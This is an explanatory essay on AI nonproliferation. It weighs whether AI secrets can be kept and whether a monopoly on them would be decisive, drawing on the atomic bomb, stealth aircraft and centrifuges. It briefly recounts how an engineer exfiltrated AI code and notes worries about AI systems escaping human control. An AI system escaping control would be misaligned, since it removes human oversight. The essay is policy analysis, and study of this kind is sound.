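# Can AI Knowledge Be Kept Secret, and Would Keeping It Give a State a Decisive Advantage?

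## What are the two questions behind AI nonproliferation?

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain a powerful AI capability. The term comes from nuclear policy, where governments have tried since the 1960s to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons. In AI, it includes restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad, tighter security at the companies that build the most capable models, and limits on publishing research or releasing models for download. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. American companies build the strongest models, Chinese companies are not far behind, and American policymakers argue about how to widen or at least keep the lead.

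Behind the debate lies a forecast. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most cognitive work, and after that superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some writers expect that a state that got there first, and alone, could dominate every other state. Authors seldom write the resulting case for secrecy out in full, but it comes to this:

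1. A state can keep the knowledge behind advanced AI from its adversaries.
2. Holding that knowledge alone would give the state a decisive advantage over them.
3. Therefore the state should lock the knowledge up.

Premise 1 is an answer to the feasibility question, which is whether a state can keep a particular piece of AI knowledge from its adversaries, for how long, and what it would have to spend or give up to do so. Premise 2 is an answer to the advantage question, which is whether being the only one with that knowledge would give the state a decisive advantage over its rivals.

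The conclusion needs both. Suppose the knowledge would be decisive, but spies carry it off within weeks. The state has then paid for vaults and clearances, and slowed its own researchers, while its rivals have the technology anyway. Or suppose the vault holds, but rivals can blunt whatever comes out of it. The state then has a well-kept secret of modest worth. (Strictly, the argument also needs a premise about cost, since a state could win a decisive advantage and still pay too much for it.)

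Evidence for one premise is not evidence for the other. In early 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, he pasted it into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. The case is evidence about how hard code is to guard, but not about what an army could do with it. The Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with far better technology defeated the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours, suggests how much a technological lead can matter, but not whether anyone could have kept the technology from Iraq.

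### What there is to keep, and what it would be worth

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Whoever has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training better models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how states might police limits on AI research, describes them as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Stealing weights gives a thief one finished model, while stolen methods can be used for every later model, though the thief has to do the training.

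Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people and teams have but documents do not fully convey. Some of it can stop being tacit when someone writes it down. A letter in Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders* gives the example of the fabric gloves that workers need when they assemble uranium centrifuges. Once that tip is printed, anyone can look it up.

Compute, the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run AI models, is separate from knowledge, but it limits what a thief can do with stolen knowledge. Controls on chip exports can therefore slow a rival down, but they don't change how secure the secrets are.

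The holder is the state that has the secret knowledge. Its lead is the number of months between when it reaches a capability and when its nearest rival does. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position.

Authors vary the wording of that last definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) requires superiority sufficient for military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The difference matters if the dominance is temporary. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be only temporary, which by their own definition would not be a decisive advantage. The people whom Amadori and colleagues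 group under a "dominance doctrine" expect the holder to make its position permanent by stopping every other AI program, by threat or by force, while it is dominant.

### An author who asserts both premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The series is a useful example because it covers theft and military power in separate essays that can each be read alone.

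Aschenbrenner argued that AI labs in 2024 were doing little to prevent theft of their secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and an employee could give a competitor the recipe for a better model in an hour-long call. He did not think tacit knowledge would protect the labs, because Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs and lacked only the recipe. Yet he also thought the secrets were "defensible", because perhaps only a few dozen people need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works, and a lab could vet and monitor that many. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could explain their methods in an hour. He thought model weights would be harder to protect. He cited a security expert's estimate that China would probably succeed in stealing them if it made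 theft its top priority, even after a crash security effort by private companies, and that getting the odds below 10% would take something like a government project.

So in his version of premise 1, the United States could keep the knowledge secret only if its labs improved their security. Otherwise, he predicted, they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

That window closed in June 2026. A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic estimated in *2028* (2026) that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner had expected a lead of years if the labs guarded their methods, so the gap did stay small, as he feared. But Anthropic explained it differently, crediting Chinese talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic was lobbying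 for action on chips and distillation at the time, and successful espionage seldom becomes public, so his forecast of leaked breakthroughs remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

The essay on military power rests on different grounds. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century's progress in military technology in under a decade. He compared the resulting gap to the Gulf War, in which he put the coalition's technological edge at 20 to 30 years and its losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began improving themselves very fast. The advantage would probably extend to nuclear-armed rivals, he thought, since better sensors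 could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors.

No state has yet had sole possession of a superintelligence, so events have not tested whether it would give a state a decisive advantage. A theft from an AI lab would not test this either. A reader persuaded by the security essay that Chinese intelligence can get into San Francisco's labs does not yet have a reason to believe that drones can find every missile launcher.

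### How long, from whom, and over whom

Neither question has a yes-or-no answer. Whether AI knowledge can be kept secret depends on who is trying to steal it. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework set out security levels from 0 to 4. According to Aschenbrenner, roughly level 1.5 would hold off well-resourced terrorists or criminals, level 3 would hold off a state like North Korea, and level 4 would give a lab some chance against the most capable states. He noted that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. A lab could reach level 3, and so keep its weights from nearly everyone, but still lose them to the one adversary that the argument is about.

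The value of an advantage also depends on the rival. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but China has them now, so an advantage that would settle a war with Iraq might only frighten China. Claims about the size of the advantage differ too. Aschenbrenner wrote of complete dominance. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be "enormously advantageous", but it rejected the idea of a race with a finish line and described a continuing contest instead. Both argue for staying ahead, but only Aschenbrenner's claim is premise 2 as written above. A reader who accepts the milder claim can still favor guarding secrets because an advantage is worth having, but that reason justifies only ordinary sacrifices.

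When both answers are matters of degree, the argument for nonproliferation holds only if secrecy can protect a lead at least as long as the one that would be decisive. Suppose secrecy and a head start together give the holder six months. That could be plenty in Aschenbrenner's fast scenario, but in his slower one the holder needs at least a year, so the same secret, kept equally well, would not be enough.

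Sceptics attack different parts of this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some analysts who deny premise 1 because they think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. His objection would stand even if no secret ever leaked. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that any state would get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive, an objection that bears on both premises.

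### Rival states, and terrorists and criminals

Everything so far concerns denying knowledge to a rival state, where the stake is relative power. If the rival catches up, the state keeping the secret loses its advantage, even if the rival never harms anyone. Denying knowledge to terrorists or criminals is meant to prevent harm. A group that nobody expects to overtake the United States might still use a single capability to do serious damage, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.

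That harm is a current concern. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risk now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible possibility.

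In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why the two cases behave differently over time by separating frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so regulators focused on the frontier need to monitor only a few very large projects. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

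If a holder keeps a steady twelve-month lead for ten years, it succeeds against a rival state, because the rival is always a year behind. But the same lead only delays terrorists, since each dangerous ability still reaches the rival after a year and, as costs fall, reaches small groups some time after that. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, time in which a society can prepare.

The two cases also differ in who has reason to cooperate. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations explore whether their governments could coordinate to prevent non-state actors from misusing AI. It is hard to imagine them exploring together how to preserve America's lead over China.

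The purpose of denying a technology matters more than whether the party being denied is a state. North Korea is a state, but the worry about it is mostly the harm it could do. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States works to keep nuclear weapons from such states even though it would remain far ahead of them even if they had them.

Many arguments blur the two purposes, partly because the same security measure can serve both. Weights that a Chinese intelligence service cannot steal are also safe from a criminal gang. Aschenbrenner moves from China to terrorists and rogue states within a few paragraphs, which is reasonable when the subject is securing weights. Blurring the purposes becomes a problem when people use a reason that belongs to one to justify a measure suited to the other. In the *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder told a committee of the US House of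 Representatives that AI was as much a proliferation problem as a great-power one, because people can misuse AI systems and because the systems can do things their makers did not intend. His first remedy was to keep advanced chips from China. He connected the remedy to these risks by saying that Chinese models lacked the safeguards American companies apply. But limiting how many chips a large Chinese lab can buy does little about a terrorist with a model that already exists. Toner argues more generally that chip controls are useless against someone stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce how many players can train frontier models.

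Critics of nonproliferation also mix the two questions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against nonproliferation as a defense against misuse, partly because adversaries, "especially nation-states", can match frontier capabilities within months. But how fast a state with its own laboratories catches up is poor evidence of how fast a terrorist cell does. Their better reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, including a terrorist cell, trail the frontier by only a few months.

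Toner suspects that some of the blurring is tactical, because stopping bioterrorists sounds more respectable than the other aims. The paper she was answering, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, kept the purposes apart. Its nonproliferation measures were for malicious actors, and a separate section dealt with competition between great powers. But when she pressed other advocates who spoke in public about hackers and bioterrorists, she often found that they worried at least as much about AI systems escaping human control, and that they also wanted to stop China from stealing American models.

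The one overlap between the cases is that a rival state's companies could catch up and then release their models as open weights, which would make them available to everyone. Anthropic makes this argument about Chinese labs, but adds that they have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

For rival states alone, the possible answers give four combinations:

| Can the state keep the knowledge? | Would holding it alone be decisive? | Resulting situation |
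|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The holder can dominate its rivals. |
| Yes | No | The holder has a safe secret and, at most, an edge. |
| No | Yes | Sole possession would bring dominance, but no state keeps it long enough. |
| No | No | The knowledge spreads, and no state could have dominated with it anyway. |

Aschenbrenner believed that in 2024 the United States was developing knowledge that would give it a decisive advantage but could not keep it secret, and that military-grade security would fix this. If Fearon's objection is right, the knowledge protected by that security would not be enough for dominance.

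## How did governments weigh the two questions before AI?

American scientists took up both questions before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret memorandum about where their work would lead. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) became famous for arguing against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but it also discussed two proposals for protecting the United States once such weapons existed. One was to keep American discoveries secret indefinitely, and the other was to build bombs so fast that no country would dare to attack.

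The committee answered that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because the basic physics was already common knowledge. British scientists knew almost everything except some engineering processes, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Soviet scientists had understood the essentials by 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the Americans tried to hide them. After the war, people who had worked on the bomb would also move to different universities and continue working on closely related problems. Nor did the committee think the West could monopolize the world's uranium, because the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside Western control and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had large deposits of its own. The committee's reasoning was almost entirely about rediscovery, in which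 a rival reaches the same knowledge through its own work, and it did not discuss spies.

On the second proposal, Franck and colleagues granted that American industry could produce more and better bombs than any other country's, but denied that this would make the country safe. A rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities beforehand. They expected that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city, so an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could hope to flatten 500 square miles or more. A larger American arsenal would not shrink that area. Short of an international agreement, the only protection they saw was to spread the country's people and factories so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

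The committee asked a question close to the advantage question, which was whether having more bombs than an armed rival would bring safety. It wrote little about what the United States could do while no rival had any. But its members guessed that other nations would need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even. If an agreement looked unlikely, they argued, the government should delay showing the weapon. Rivals would then join the race reluctantly, without knowing whether such a bomb could work, while the United States built a large stockpile over five or six years. So the scientists saw a short-term use for secrecy, even though they thought it foolish to rely on it for long.

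### How long the atomic secret lasted

The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that the main aim of wartime secrecy was to keep Germany from learning that the Allies were working on an atomic bomb. Germany never built one, but he warns that this is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, since German officials might have heard about the project and not believed it.

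The secrecy around the Manhattan Project failed against the Soviet Union. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), people believe that Stalin knew about the project long before Harry Truman did. The most important spies were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services. The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, and historians identified him only in 2019. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that the Soviets obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in total.

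The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. Moscow received it from two separate sources, which made it less likely to be American disinformation. The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up the relevant ores around the world, and *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) says he considered this even more important to the American monopoly than secrecy. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the poor ore left to the Soviets made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest kind of bomb. The ore was good enough for making plutonium, but plutonium does not work in that kind of bomb, so they needed the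 implosion design. The ore came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, according to The New York Review of Books, much as the Franck committee had feared.

The United States published some of the knowledge itself. On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, newspapers could use an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report outlined how the Americans had produced plutonium and enriched uranium. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that it was meant to show former project workers and journalists what was secret and what was not. Officials had judged that they could not keep the basic science or the general nature of the huge industrial plants secret, so they withheld only the details.

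Groves and his critics disagreed about whether the line was in the right place. Groves thought the valuable secrets were technical details, and that reporters would soon work out the big picture anyway. His critics thought a rival most needed the big picture, because it showed which of several very expensive methods had worked. Gordin sides mostly with the critics. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. They also read it closely. The first edition contained a sentence revealing that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running. Someone removed the sentence from the next edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it, word for word, in the Russian translation.

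The book and the spies also made up for each other's limits. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he had to present the stolen results in seminars as his own suggestions, according to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) account based on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. But he could hand a published book to anyone.

Neither would have mattered much if Soviet leaders had not wanted a bomb. Stalin and his circle were well informed about the Manhattan Project by mid-1945, yet they felt no hurry even as the Americans prepared their first test. The Carnegie account quotes a KGB officer who said that Lavrenty Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, doubted his own sources. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and Stalin ordered a crash program at once. The Franck committee had correctly predicted that proof of the bomb would speed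 up rival programs.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. That was 49 months after the first American test. Estimates of how much of this speed it owed to spies vary:

- Holloway thinks that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which puts the saving at two to three years.
- FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, mentions estimates of about two years.
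- Gordin thinks it uncertain that they saved any time at all, because they checked and reworked everything they stole. He does think that espionage spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

Holloway's figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, but he studied the Soviet program closely, and checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. Even by his estimate, perfect security would have extended a four-year lead to six or seven years, which is a real gain but far from a permanent monopoly.

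Few Americans expected the Soviet atomic test. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that predictions made after Japan's surrender ranged from two years to 20 to never, and that the news shocked nearly everyone. The forecasting problem was easy by today's standards, since forecasters had only one adversary to consider and already understood the technology. The Franck committee's estimate of three or four years was close, though partly by luck, because it made no allowance for spies. Its looser claim that secrecy would last only a few years holds with or without them.

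### What four years of monopoly obtained

For those 49 months the United States was as clear an example as history provides of a state that was the only holder of a powerful weapon, yet it did not get its way on most of the things it cared about. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers flew in food and coal for almost a year. The Chinese Communists were close to winning their civil war when the monopoly ended.

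The United States could not trade its atomic monopoly for a settlement either. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a government committee, proposed placing atomic energy under an international agency. The report acknowledged that this would mean sharing American knowledge, but argued that sharing would only speed up the loss of a monopoly that "will inevitably disappear." Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. The Soviet government feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and refused to endorse it.

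The American nuclear monopoly probably did make Stalin somewhat more cautious. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev write that he at first refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention, and agreed in 1950 partly because he now had a bomb of his own. The Communist victory in China also encouraged him. He may have left the Berlin airlift alone for similar reasons, though nobody can show that. But the monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, since the country could neither impose its preferred outcomes nor keep its position.

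One explanation is that the United States chose not to use its position. FAS takes this view, noting that the West was not inclined toward preventive war or risky expansion during its window of opportunity. If so, a more ruthless government might have gained much more. Another is that the United States could not have done much. By the government's later count, it had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by marching into Western Europe. Both explanations probably hold some truth, but the small stockpile deserves more attention than it usually gets. The United States knew how to make a bomb in 1945 but had no significant arsenal until about 1948. Conversion, the work of turning knowledge into fielded weapons and then into results, used up most of the lead.

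Ted Hall did expect the monopoly to be decisive, and that was part of his reason for giving the secret away. He told his Soviet contact that his information would keep the Soviet Union from becoming a power "subjected to blackmail".

### A test for university research in 1982

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet military was relying heavily on American science. The National Academies, which advise the government on scientific questions, set up a panel under the physicist Dale Corson. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviets were acquiring a lot of American technology and that some of the losses had done damage. But it blamed equipment purchases, illegal trade and espionage far more than open science. Nobody could show the panel a documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a serious loss.

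It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science reaches application quickly. | Advantage: a rival could use the knowledge before it goes out of date. |
| It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques. | Advantage |
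| Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage. | Advantage |
| The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that could also be the source have equally secure controls. | Feasibility |

The panel's test had the same structure as the argument for secrecy in AI, because a technology had to meet every condition. But the panel set a lower bar for advantage, requiring only that a transfer bring a "significant" military gain, which is far short of dominance. Research on monoclonal antibodies failed the test because it had no obvious military use, and aerodynamics failed because the field was mature and moved slowly. Parts of microelectronics came closest to passing.

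The single feasibility condition was important. The panel warned against assuming that a control would permanently deny a technology to the Soviet military, because Americans had a monopoly on only a fraction of all technology, information leaks even under heavy guard, and other people make the same discoveries in time. The panel gave the atomic bomb as its example, and suggested that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. Once one country has shown that something can be done, others can invest in it with confidence.

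The panel did think know-how was worth guarding, especially the practical steps for manufacturing something. It observed that people rarely pass on such knowledge well in writing or in a short conversation, and that they learn it by working alongside experts for a long time. It therefore saw little danger in a foreign scientist glancing at equipment, and more in one who spent months in a research team.

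The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" as a general strategy. The United States would accept some leakage and stay ahead by inventing faster, which open communication helps scientists do. On this view, a country can keep its lead without keeping the underlying knowledge secret, provided it learns faster than its rivals copy. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz later took this case for openness further.

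### Classification rules and information that is born secret

Officials who classify documents work under looser rules than the Corson panel proposed for universities. In Executive Order 13526 (2009), President Obama let an official classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. One category covers scientific and technological matters related to national security. The order also barred officials from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

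The damage requirement relates only weakly to the advantage question, because disclosure could hurt the United States even if secrecy gave the country little or no advantage. The requirement of government control barely addresses feasibility. It establishes that the government has the information, but not whether a rival also has it or could work it out. The order contained a more practical test for information that the government had already declassified and released. An agency could reclassify it only if, among other things, the agency could reasonably recover the material without drawing attention to it.

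American courts defer to agencies on what counts as properly classified, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history and guide written for classifiers in the US Department of Energy. As of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's decision to reject an agency's claim that documents were classified. Quist also notes that the United States had almost no restrictions on scientific exchange before 1940. Scientists were the first to withhold results on nuclear fission, and they did so voluntarily because they feared helping Germany. By 2015, officials were making 53,425 new classification decisions a year, on top of 52.8 million documents that reused material already classified, according to Shapin's review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

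With so much discretion, officials can use secrecy for purposes unrelated to either question. When a member of the Franck committee asked to publish its report in 1946, the Manhattan Project's censors cut several passages that Wellerstein considers purely political. He later found an original in the National Archives with a sentence crossed out so heavily that it had gone unread for decades. In that sentence, the committee warned that if the United States used the bomb early and without warning, other nations might regard the country as something like a new Germany.

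Most information is public until an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing and making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government applied the doctrine to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, and classified the bomb design he had produced from public sources in 1976.

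In 1979 the government invoked the doctrine in court to try to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing Howard Morland's explanation of the hydrogen bomb, which he had pieced together from public material and interviews. The government conceded that the facts were public but argued that nobody had put them together before. A federal judge blocked publication. While the case was on appeal, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped its suit. Morland's article appeared that November.

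The doctrine treats any such knowledge as dangerous, whether or not secrecy can still work. It in effect bans rediscovery, but only for people whom American courts can reach. Zhang and Henderson think it could apply to AI. If anyone can extract a weapon design from an open-weight model, the model itself might be born secret. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter it, perhaps only the answers would be.

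### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft are the reverse of the Soviet bomb. A Soviet author wrote a key piece of the theory, and it was openly available, but the United States was the first to turn it into a weapon.

Stealth technology was meant to make aircraft hard for radar to detect. The distance at which radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the beam. The Pentagon wanted to cut that distance by a factor of 10, so engineers had to cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000 (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). A rival who copied only part of the technology would have gained little, because a tenfold cut in cross-section shortens the detection distance by only 44 percent.

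To reach such figures, designers had to calculate how an aircraft's shape scatters radar waves, and the existing theory had gaps. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to fill them and published his work openly in Russian. The US Air Force had it translated, and engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop recognized it as a breakthrough and built it into their methods.

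The Soviets had heard of the American stealth program from the aviation press by 1975, before the Pentagon gave it the highest level of protection in 1976. They still could not match it, which Westwick attributes largely to manufacturing. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secretive design shop, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier aircraft even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. Stealth aircraft required similar skill, since some of the materials that absorb radar waves changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and workers on the shop floor had to learn how to handle them. The United States was also strong in the computers that calculated radar scattering and kept unstable aircraft in the air. So the Soviets knew a key theory and knew the program existed, but they lacked the tacit knowledge and industrial base to build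 comparable aircraft.

Iraq's radars could not find American stealth aircraft in 1991, and Iraq shot none of them down. Eight years later, a Serbian crew shot one down with an old Soviet missile system. The effect of stealth against the Soviet Union is harder to judge because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought. Some American strategists argued in the 1980s that stealth and precision weapons could replace nuclear weapons for many missions, but Westwick finds that nuclear doctrine was too resistant to change for that to happen. He also points out that secrecy limited the program's use as a deterrent, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The government announced the program in 1980 but did not publicly disclose the F-117, the stealth aircraft it later used over Iraq, until 1988.

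### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, leaving the gas near the center richer in the uranium-235 that bombs need. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them in a chain. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and gave up, partly because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, a scientist the Soviets had taken prisoner, helped develop a smaller, simpler design and reproduced it in the United States after his release.

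American officials quickly saw the danger that gas centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 study by the contractor Union Carbide, which estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges, and that a country with little industry would need about eight years with outside help. A small centrifuge plant would run on four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method, so it would be easier to hide. According to the National Security Archive, which cites research by the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months.

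John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could keep centrifuge technology secret, but thought it "worth trying". According to the National Security Archive, the commission worried that its own controls would be irrelevant if West German and Dutch engineers, who were also developing centrifuges, continued to work openly. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify the technology. Burr reports that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

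Less than 15 years after the agreement, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology while working in the Netherlands. His network bought the parts for Pakistan's plant through front companies and later supplied equipment and designs to Iran. The leak came through an ally, the weakness that the Corson panel's fourth condition was meant to identify.

Kemp thinks better enforcement would not have solved the problem. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. He examined 21 centrifuge programs and, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, found that 14 countries had succeeded with very modest technical and human resources. He wrote that the technology had not advanced while states had become more capable. *Progress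 in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that, in 2014, a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would cost as little as $20 million and be the size of a school cafeteria.

Other specialists read the record differently. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the spread of the technology, emphasizes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign suppliers. If that is right, controls on suppliers could work, but in practice they were not effective enough. David Albright, who helped to inspect Iraq's program, said at the Wilson Center that a German company had become a key supplier and that only the 1991 Gulf War stopped the program. Kemp's 14 successes show what a state can do by itself, but several of them were industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, and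 the states that most worried Washington took the easier route of buying parts. Kemp would still keep some controls because they hinder badly organized programs, such as Libya's, and the development of more advanced centrifuges.

More countries acquired centrifuges than built bombs. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries able to build nuclear weapons did not, some because they valued their ties to the United States and others because they saw no threat that required a bomb. He concludes that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Secrecy and export controls cannot change those reasons, though they may give diplomats time to do so.

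### What carries over to software

A spy could steal the design of an atomic bomb, but the spy's government still needed an industry to build it, including plants to produce the plutonium. Algorithmic secrets are like that design, because a thief still has to train a model with them, but model weights are more like a finished bomb. No rival in these cases could steal the whole arsenal by copying a file, so the cases don't show how long such a file would stay safe.

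The implosion design was more useful to the Soviets because it let them use materials they could get. Likewise, a stolen method for training models with less compute would weaken chip export controls, so a government that relies on those controls has an extra reason to guard such methods.

Stealth is a less reassuring precedent for AI than it looks, because the Soviets lacked the workshops and computers to use what they knew. Westwick notes that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has a flourishing high-tech industry, and that AI has large commercial markets, which stealth never did. If Aschenbrenner is right that Chinese engineers lack only the knowledge of how to build advanced AI, they lack much less than the Soviet aircraft builders did.

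Centrifuges are a guide to only half of the AI problem. The machine that Khan stole had to enrich uranium, which a design from the 1960s still does, but it did not have to be the best in the world. Toner's fixed-capability targets are similar, in that a dangerous ability comes within reach of more and more people. Centrifuges are little help in understanding a contest between two states at the frontier, where a two-year-old secret may no longer be worth stealing.

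The bomb is an even weaker guide to the advantage question. The United States gained little from its monopoly partly because bombs were scarce and took years to build. A state with a powerful model could run as many copies as its chips allow, so it might use up less of its lead turning the technology into usable power. But having many copies would not remove the other kinds of limits the United States faced in the 1940s, such as its unwillingness to start a war and an opponent that could retaliate against an ally.

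The historical record is also skewed, because secrets that held leave less evidence. Historians can study the atomic spies because someone caught them or opened the files, and they can date the failure of the centrifuge secret because Pakistan built a plant. Britain's codebreaking in the Second World War is an example of a secret that held. Britain read much of Germany's encrypted radio traffic, and the German command never worked out that its cipher machine had been broken. The famous cases therefore probably make secrecy look weaker than it has been, though nobody can measure by how much.

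## What AI knowledge would have to be kept secret, and how does it leak?

An AI lab holds at least five kinds of knowledge that a rival state might want: its model weights, its algorithmic secrets, its training data, the tacit knowledge of its staff, and the bare fact that something can be done. These leak in different ways, so a lab can keep its weights secure and still reveal a method if someone overhears two engineers discussing it on a train.

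### Model weights

The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) take up terabytes of storage. They are stored on the servers that train the model and on the servers that run it for customers. Few employees need direct access to the weights, since most can use software that sends the model a question and returns its answer.

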